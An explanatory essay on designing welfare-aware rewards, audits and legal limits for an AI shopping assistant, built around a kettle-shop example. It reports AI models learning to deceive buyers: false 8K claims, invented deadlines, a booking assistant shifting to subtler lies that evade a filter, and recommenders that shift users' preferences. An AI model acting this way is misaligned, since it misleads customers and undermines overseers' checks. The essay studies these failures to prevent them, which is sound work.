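Comparing how much a buyer values a product under two descriptions is harder in a shop than in a laboratory, because a visitor who has just discussed a kettle will recognise it in the second description. The shop could give the two descriptions to separate random groups, but it would then learn only the average gap. If an assistant led half its visitors to overvalue a kettle by £10 and the other half to undervalue it by £10, the average gap would be zero.

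### Asking after the buyer knows how it turned out

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to a test of a welfare-aware reward for a shopping assistant. They trained small language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features and had to ask. One set learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the shopper had found out whether the product met their requirement. A larger language model played the shoppers and simulated what happened after the purchase.

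The researchers judged the results with a measure much like G without the baseline. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid £60 when a £30 product would have done scored 0.5.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this measure fell below zero. The trained model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did. The model trained on later ratings said that none of them did. The researchers then tested versions of both models with 200 people:

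| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share choosing to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is good evidence that when a rating is collected can affect whether a model learns to mislead. The method works because the simulated outcome depends on the product's real features, so the assistant can't improve it by raising the shopper's hopes.

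But the task was easier than most shopping because each participant had a stated requirement that anyone could check. Few people can specify what makes a kettle pleasant to live with. Liang and colleagues also gave no further information to participants who hadn't bought anything. Those people couldn't tell whether they had avoided a mistake or missed a good product, so their later ratings couldn't reward the assistant differently in the two cases.

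### Effects that build up over months

Some harm appears only in how customers behave later. Google has studied this on its search page, where people who see poor ads gradually stop looking at ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated this slow change from the immediate effect of different ads by showing two groups different ads for a long period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicks during that final period had to come from what people had learned earlier.

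That design can measure the change only at the end, so they added another group to track it as it happened. Each day they randomly picked new people from a large pool that normally saw the standard ads, and showed them the experimental ads for that day only. Comparing these newcomers with people who had seen the experimental ads for weeks isolates the effect of long exposure, because both groups see the same ads that day.

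The work led Google, when ranking ads, to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked, and to cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, although short tests had suggested that more ads meant more revenue. Measuring welfare therefore need not cost a seller money.

A kettle shop would find the method harder to use. Google's studies usually took about three months each, and most people don't buy a second kettle that soon. Even if they did, the shop would need about 13,500 returning customers per group to detect whether past false deadlines had cut the share who buy from 10% to 9%. The method also depends on customers finding out that the deadline was false.

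A shop can, however, keep a permanent comparison group. According to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands of experiments a day and hold back a group of users who get none of the changes, to measure the combined effect over time. If the kettle shop always gave plain advice to a random 5% of its visitors, it could estimate the second term of G and would notice if many small changes to the assistant added up to harm.

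### What each signal leaves out

| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Within weeks | Unwanted purchases that people keep, and everyone who didn't buy |
| Repeat custom | After months or years | Deception that customers never discover, and things people buy only once |
| A later survey | Within weeks | People who don't answer, and facts that buyers still don't know |
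| Informed re-choice by a random sample | Soon after the sale | Problems that appear only in use, and people who didn't buy unless the shop includes them |
| A control group given plain advice | As soon as the outcome it is compared on | Whether an outcome was good, which needs one of the other signals |

Informed re-choice comes closest to the definition. The shop picks some customers at random, tells them the relevant facts and how the assistant influenced them, and lets them keep the kettle, swap it or get their money back at no cost. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about one in six buyers under open persuasion gave up their book after a similar debriefing. The shop should also make the offer to some people who left without buying, since they might want the kettle after all.

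The best approach is probably to combine informed re-choice on a small sample with a control group, and use returns and surveys for the rest. A shop may not want to do this, because debriefing buyers about a false deadline means admitting that it misled them, so an outside auditor might have to do it instead.

### Learning from answers that arrive late

With a welfare-aware reward, LinUCB may have to wait weeks before it can update its records. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to rewards that arrive late. A customer who decides not to buy never sends a signal, so LinUCB can't distinguish a refusal from a purchase that is still to come. The adapted version counts each reward as zero until it arrives, and ignores any that arrive after a cut-off.

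Missing the late rewards makes every tactic look worse than it is. If 80% of rewards arrive in time, the program estimates each tactic's payoff at 80% of its true value, and the ranking stays the same. But Vernade and colleagues assume that the delay doesn't depend on the action, which may be false for sales tactics. Suppose the shop counts confirmed endorsements, and 80% of them arrive in time after plain advice but 95% after false urgency. True payoffs of 0.09 for plain advice and 0.08 for false urgency then become scores of 0.072 and 0.076, and the program picks false urgency even though plain advice is better.

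If a shop credits its assistant for a sale immediately and removes the credit when the buyer returns the kettle, an assistant that uses false urgency to sell unwanted kettles gets full credit for them until the returns come in. The shop can avoid this by confirming that the buyer has kept the kettle before giving any credit, but the assistant then learns more slowly about every tactic.

Early signs can shorten the wait for long-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal was to keep people listening over 60 days. Its program uses patterns from older podcasts to update its estimate of the 60-day result as each day's listening data arrives. In simulations based on Spotify's data, it did almost as well as a program given the full result immediately. A program that used only whether people came back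 on the second day did poorly, and its losses kept growing.

Without those older patterns, the method did no better than a program that waited the full 60 days. A shop could learn from past sales how complaints and cancellations in the first week predict later endorsement. But a new manipulative tactic might not follow that pattern, for instance if it left buyers pleased with their bargain for a month, so the shop would still need to check final outcomes for every new tactic.

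### Buyers who don't answer

Missing survey answers can undo the benefit of the better reward. Suppose the shop emails every hurried buyer to ask whether they stand by their purchase. Of the buyers who stand by it, 40% reply, but only 20% of the others do. The endorsement rate among replies is then 95% after plain advice, when the true rate is 90%, and 57% after false urgency, when the true rate is 40%. Multiplying these inflated rates by the purchase rates gives scores of 0.095 for plain advice and 0.114 for false urgency, so the learner goes back to the false deadline even though every reply is honest.

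*USM* (2024) describes a recommender system that addresses this by predicting how likely each user is to respond and using the prediction to correct its model of survey answers. In the simplest such correction, an answer from someone with a one in five chance of responding counts five times. That works if the reasons for not answering appear in the shop's data, such as age or past purchases. It fails in the example above, where the chance of replying depends on the answer itself. In that case, the shop would have to choose a small random sample and use payments and reminders to get nearly everyone in it to reply.

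### Caution where harm is unknown

With a better reward, LinUCB's confidence bonus still favours tactics with few recorded results. Suppose the shop rewards endorsed purchases and LinUCB's predictions are already correct, at 0.09 for plain advice and 0.08 for false urgency. It has 399 results for plain advice and only 24 for false urgency. With α at 0.5, the bonuses are 0.025 and 0.10, so the scores are 0.115 and 0.18, and LinUCB chooses false urgency. If few buyers shown false urgency answer the survey, and the program learns only from answers, the bonus stays large and LinUCB keeps using a tactic whose harm nobody has measured.

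Delay makes this worse. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) includes a version of LinUCB that updates its records only when a payoff arrives. If the kettle shop used it with a 30-day wait and added false urgency as a new tactic, the exploration bonus for that tactic would not shrink during the first month. Every hurried visitor, about 3,000 people, would hear the false deadline before the first result arrived. A cap on how many people can hear a new tactic while results are pending would prevent this.

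The simplest cautious rule is to subtract the bonus instead of adding it:

x′θ − α√(x′A⁻¹x)

In the example with 24 results, the scores become 0.065 for plain advice and −0.02 for false urgency, so the program gives plain advice. But this rule also blocks good ideas. The two-line answer might suit hurried visitors best, but it would start with no results and a large deduction, so the program would never try it.

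Researchers have proposed ways to explore within limits. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) requires the program's total reward to stay above a set fraction of what an existing policy would have received. The program falls back on that policy whenever a trial might break the limit. The rule protects only what the reward measures. If the reward is purchases, the rule protects the shop's sales and does nothing to stop false urgency, which sells twice as much to people in a hurry. It protects buyers if the reward is G plus the value of plain advice, but the shop should still apply it to each group separately, because gains for ordinary visitors could otherwise offset harm to hurried ones.

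*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) measures an unwanted outcome separately from the reward and requires the program to keep it within a limit from the first round. That is possible only if the program starts with an action whose level of that outcome is known and below the limit. Plain advice could be that starting action. Suppose the shop will accept unendorsed purchases from at most 3% of hurried visitors, and plain advice leads to 1%. To stay within the limit on average even if everyone who hears a new tactic buys a kettle they don't want, the shop can use the tactic on only about 2% of hurried visitors, or two people a day. At that rate, gathering 200 results would take 100 days, though the shop could raise the share sooner if early results were good.

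## Whether a better reward is enough without limits on tactics

In the kettle shop, a reward for endorsed purchases leads LinUCB to stop using the false deadline, even though no rule forbids lying. People who trust measurement think such a reward is enough in general. They argue that an assistant credited only for outcomes that informed buyers stand by gains nothing by manipulating them, whereas a list of forbidden tactics covers only those that someone thought of.

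One reply is that a capable learner will find the gaps in any measure. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues showing that after too much training on a learned reward, the score stops tracking the real goal. An assistant scored on a survey a week after the sale might learn to end every chat by congratulating buyers on their choice, because that leads to more favorable answers.

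Others object that deceiving people is wrong even when they end up satisfied. Suppose the kettle is so good that hurried visitors endorse 90% of their purchases after either tactic. Of 100 who hear the false deadline, 20 buy and 18 endorse the purchase, compared with 10 buyers and nine endorsements per 100 after plain advice. Even if an unwanted kettle counts as a loss as large as the gain from a wanted one, the lie scores 0.16 per visitor and plain advice 0.08. The 80 people who heard the lie and left don't affect the score. Because this reward favors the lie, anyone who objects to the lie itself needs a rule against it.

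### When the assistant changes the judgement it is scored on

A welfare measure can fail even if nobody lies and every buyer answers the survey. Suppose a visitor knows all the relevant facts and values the £60 kettle at £45. The assistant talks about how much guests notice a kitchen, and the visitor comes to value the kettle at £70. Buying it leaves them £15 worse off by the first valuation and £10 better off by the second. A debriefing can't settle which valuation is right, because the visitor isn't mistaken about any fact. If the shop trains the assistant on what buyers think after the sale, it rewards the assistant for changing their tastes to suit the shop's stock.

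*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. The model tracks the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which is anything that affects how they judge the assistant's actions. An action can change the cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own rewards. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to normal.

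| Bob's state | Reward for leaving him alone | Reward for showing him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose we score each round by the judgement Bob holds at that moment, and he starts in his natural state. Over n rounds, leaving him alone earns 10n, and showing him the theories every time earns −100 + 100(n − 1). Over two rounds, leaving him alone earns more (20 versus 0), but over three rounds, showing him the theories earns more (100 versus 30). A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him, although he would have hated the idea at the start.

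Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. They differ in whose judgement counts:

| Judgement that counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | The system converts Bob if it has three rounds or more |
| The person's final judgement of everything that happened | The system converts Bob even if it has only one round |
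| The person's judgement at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The judgements they would have formed without the system | The system can push people into goals they will regret |
| The judgement at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how judgements develop | The system can't help anyone improve their judgement |
| The judgement in the present round only | The system uses clickbait that costs it the person's trust later |
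| One judgement that the designers choose | The designers have to know which one is right |
| Every judgement the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | The system often has to do nothing |

The fourth definition fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't start unless someone encourages him. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so the system encourages him, and he turns out to hate being a poet.

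Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each definition can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

Another example suggests that choosing a better formula isn't enough. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudge at the time but is glad of it once she has energy. Her rewards are the same four numbers as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only those numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge the kind of influence as well as its result.

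The problem is probably milder in a shop than in therapy or teaching, where changing people is much of the point. The cautious option in the kettle shop is plain advice, which is still useful. The shop could credit the assistant for a sale only if the purchase is good by the buyer's valuation both before and after the sales talk. The £60 kettle fails this test, while a £30 kettle that someone valued at £40 before and £45 after passes. The assistant would get no credit for teaching someone to appreciate a better kettle, which seems a tolerable loss. But the shop would need to know how much buyers valued a kettle before the talk, and asking every visitor would affect some of their answers.

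### Penalising changes in what people want

Instead of choosing one judgement, designers can penalise a system for moving people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to maximise

r(uₜ) + ν₁r(u₀) + ν₂r(uₜ′)

Here r is how much the user values the item they pick, uₜ is the user's preferences at the time, u₀ is their initial preferences, and uₜ′ is what their preferences would have been by then if the recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. An item that appeals only to tastes the recommender has created scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

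The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of:

| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender led users to the same narrow set of tastes, and what they ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this, but it reduced the value users got, judged by their preferences at the time, by 30%. It worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from recorded choices, which is the kind of data a real company has.

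The method would be harder to apply in practice than in the simulation, because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation and knew the users' true preferences. The penalty also treats people's original or undisturbed tastes as safe, but following those tastes can still lead a person somewhere they don't want to be, as the example of Derek shows. In the kettle shop, a group that gets plain advice could replace the random recommendations, though it would reveal only average shifts in taste.

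Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should set limits on how they do it. They criticise the strictest of the eight definitions as nearly trivial, because inaction always passes. That is slightly unfair, since the definition prefers any action that is better by one judgement and worse by none, but such actions may be rare. Their own proposal is to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. The limit on influence is

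Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ ≤ B, with every Δ ≤ δ

where Δ is the distance at each step between the person's expected preferences with the system and with some baseline, B is the total budget, and δ is the most that preferences may differ at any one step. Other limits require that people still endorse what happened when they look back, and that the system doesn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.

The limit on factual beliefs would help buyers most. It rules out the false deadline, however well it sells, and also a true statement that leaves the visitor with a less accurate idea of the stock. The influence budget is cruder because it counts a change that helps someone the same as one that harms them. Kanwal and Tran don't test the proposal, and they leave open how to measure the distance, how large the budgets should be and which baseline to use. The baseline matters because a person's existing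 path may already be harmful, as with addiction.

### Limits that could accompany the reward

The most direct limit is to remove a tactic from the options the bandit can choose. The shop then doesn't have to expose visitors to a lie to measure its harm. A ban also rules out lies that buyers forgive, which a welfare-aware reward may favour. However, it covers only tactics that somebody has recognised.

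Enforcing a ban on a language model means checking every reply, and the checker will miss some violations. Suppose the shop replaces each false deadline it catches with plain advice. If the checker catches a particular wording 99% of the time, 10.1% of hurried visitors buy, and if it catches the wording half the time, 15% buy. Training on those sales teaches the model to use wording that the checker misses, much as the booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues switched to a subtler tactic once a filter removed its lies. The shop can deduct points for every lie it catches, but the deduction has to grow as lies get harder to catch. It must exceed 0.1 of a sale for a lie caught half the time and 0.9 for one caught a tenth of the time. Restraints needn't reduce sales much, since the examples that taught Javo to stay within the rules barely changed its selling score.

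A seller can instead maximise sales under a ceiling on measured harm:

maximise E[s(a, x)] subject to E[h(a, x) | g] ≤ c for every group g

Here s is 1 if the visitor with context x buys after tactic a, h is 1 if they make a purchase they don't endorse, and c is the ceiling. The ceiling can stop a harmful tactic that nobody has named, and it prevents high sales from offsetting unlimited harm. But the learner will still use harmful tactics up to the ceiling if they increase sales. In the earlier example, 1% of hurried visitors made an unendorsed purchase after plain advice and 12% after the false deadline. With a ceiling of 3%, the best-selling policy still uses the false deadline on about 18% of hurried visitors, since 1 + 0.18 × 11 ≈ 3.

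The ceiling also has to apply to each group of visitors separately. If ordinary visitors make unendorsed purchases 1% of the time, lying to every hurried visitor raises the rate for the whole shop only to 2.1%, still under the ceiling. A fixed penalty for each unendorsed purchase avoids this problem because it leaves the assistant no allowance to use up. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.91 of the reward for a sale, plain advice earns more reward than the false deadline for every hurried visitor. Neither the ceiling nor the penalty covers people who are lied to and buy nothing, unless h also counts lies.

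Separating recommendation from promotion addresses a different failure, steering buyers towards more profitable products. If the system that answers questions never sees margins or commissions, and its reward counts all purchases equally, it gains nothing by disparaging the £30 kettle to sell the £60 one. An outsider could test this by changing the commission and checking that the recommendations stay the same. The answering system would still have a reason to use the false deadline, which helps to sell any kettle. The promotional system would also keep learning which appeals work on whom, and the book experiment showed that a label gives buyers only weak protection.

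Separation is hard to maintain when the conversation is valuable to advertisers. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report on marketing to children for the American advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, surveyed nine technology companies. It found that seven were confirmed or likely to be showing ads inside AI chats, using chats to target ads elsewhere, or both.

An outside audit can find harm that the other limits miss, because it compares what happens to people instead of looking for known tactics. An auditor could randomly assign some visitors to plain advice and the rest to the shop's assistant, then offer every buyer in both groups an informed chance to change their mind. If the assistant lies to hurried visitors, the rate of unendorsed purchases is 2.1% instead of 1%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,000 visitors per group, or four days in a shop with 1,000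 visitors a day, and the auditor has to debrief only about 420 buyers. The auditor doesn't need to know that hurried visitors are the ones affected, though the audit could miss a tactic that targets a much smaller group.

An auditor can find harm only after it has happened, and the seller could switch to a gentler version of the assistant during the audit. Kopp points out that nobody outside the companies oversees the persuasive strategies their systems discover. Some systems classify a person in the moment, act on the result and keep no record. An auditor would therefore need access to either the live system or logs of what it inferred about each visitor and what it then did. Even with a control group, an auditor couldn't tell whether a change in buyers' tastes was for the better.

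### What the law requires

Some of these limits are already law, including Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or deliberate manipulation or deception, if this has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" how people behave. The word "effect" matters because a seller may not know what its assistant has learned.

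The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to manipulate or harm anyone, unless the result was incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and limit it. A shop that kept whichever prompt sold most and never read the chats would probably find it hard to show that it met this exception.

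The guidelines also exempt misleading statements that a generative system makes up by mistake, provided the company has warned users that this can happen. A seller might use this exemption to defend a deadline its assistant invented, but the defence looks weak if the assistant keeps inventing deadlines because they lead to sales. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, with the final interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice.

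The ban requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover the kettle shop. Regulators can consider how many people a practice affects, but the effect on each individual still has to be significant. Buying a £30 kettle that can be returned is unlikely to qualify, though taking out an unsuitable loan might. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but this doesn't include being in a hurry. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative under the guidelines.

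The Act's rules for high-risk systems offer buyers little more protection. Ordinary shopping assistants are not on the list of high-risk uses. The rules start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026).

Consumer law fits the false deadline much better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims of limited availability outright when they are made to force a quick decision. It also prohibits other misleading statements and omissions if they are likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, regulators needn't prove that anyone's behaviour changed, but the average consumer is an awkward standard for messages tailored to individuals. When a practice targets a particular group, regulators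 may consider the average member of that group, who in this case would be a hurried visitor.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar bans, which took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

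So the false deadline is unlawful in all three places, whether a manager wrote it or a bandit algorithm selected it. "Only two left at this price" could also be unlawful if the shop doesn't mention that forty more kettles arrive tomorrow, because the omission misleads buyers. Praise that changes what a visitor wants without misleading them is mostly lawful. None of these laws requires a shop to measure its buyers' welfare or keep a control group.

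### Why a seller would pay for a better reward

Carroll and colleagues warn that it is unclear how to avoid unwanted influence even when designers care only about users, and that real companies also face economic pressure to act against users' interests. An optimist could reply that manipulation also costs sellers money through returns and lost trust, so a seller who counted all its costs would avoid much of it anyway.

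The kettle shop example gives this reply some support. For every 100 hurried visitors, buyers keep 9.5 kettles on average and return 0.5 after plain advice. After the false deadline, they keep 14 and return 6. If the shop makes £5 on each £30 kettle that buyers keep, the lie brings in an extra £22.50 before the cost of handling returns. It also leads to 5.5 more returns, so it loses money if handling each return costs more than about £4. Lost trust could also make the lie unprofitable. If each customer who stops coming back would have brought in £10 of future profit, losing three of the 100 would outweigh the gain even if returns cost nothing.

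Google's decision to show fewer advertisements also suggests that considering long-term effects can be profitable. But the shop's assistant will respond to these costs only if its reward includes them. If the shop rewards only purchases, false deadlines can raise the share of visitors who buy while losing the shop money.

The costs also vary widely between products. On the £60 kettle, where the shop makes £20, a return would have to cost more than £16 before the false deadline became unprofitable. The shop loses future sales only if buyers discover the lie and would otherwise have come back. On a marketplace, an honest seller bears the full loss of sales from its honesty but shares the resulting trust with its competitors. Enforcing a ban on false deadlines against every seller would remove that disadvantage.

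A shop could start with a welfare audit instead of a new reward, since debriefing 420 buyers costs far less than collecting an informed judgement after every sale. Shops with many returns and regular customers have the most to gain from an audit. A company that sells expensive online courses has much less reason to pay for one, because it has no parcels to take back and few repeat customers to lose.
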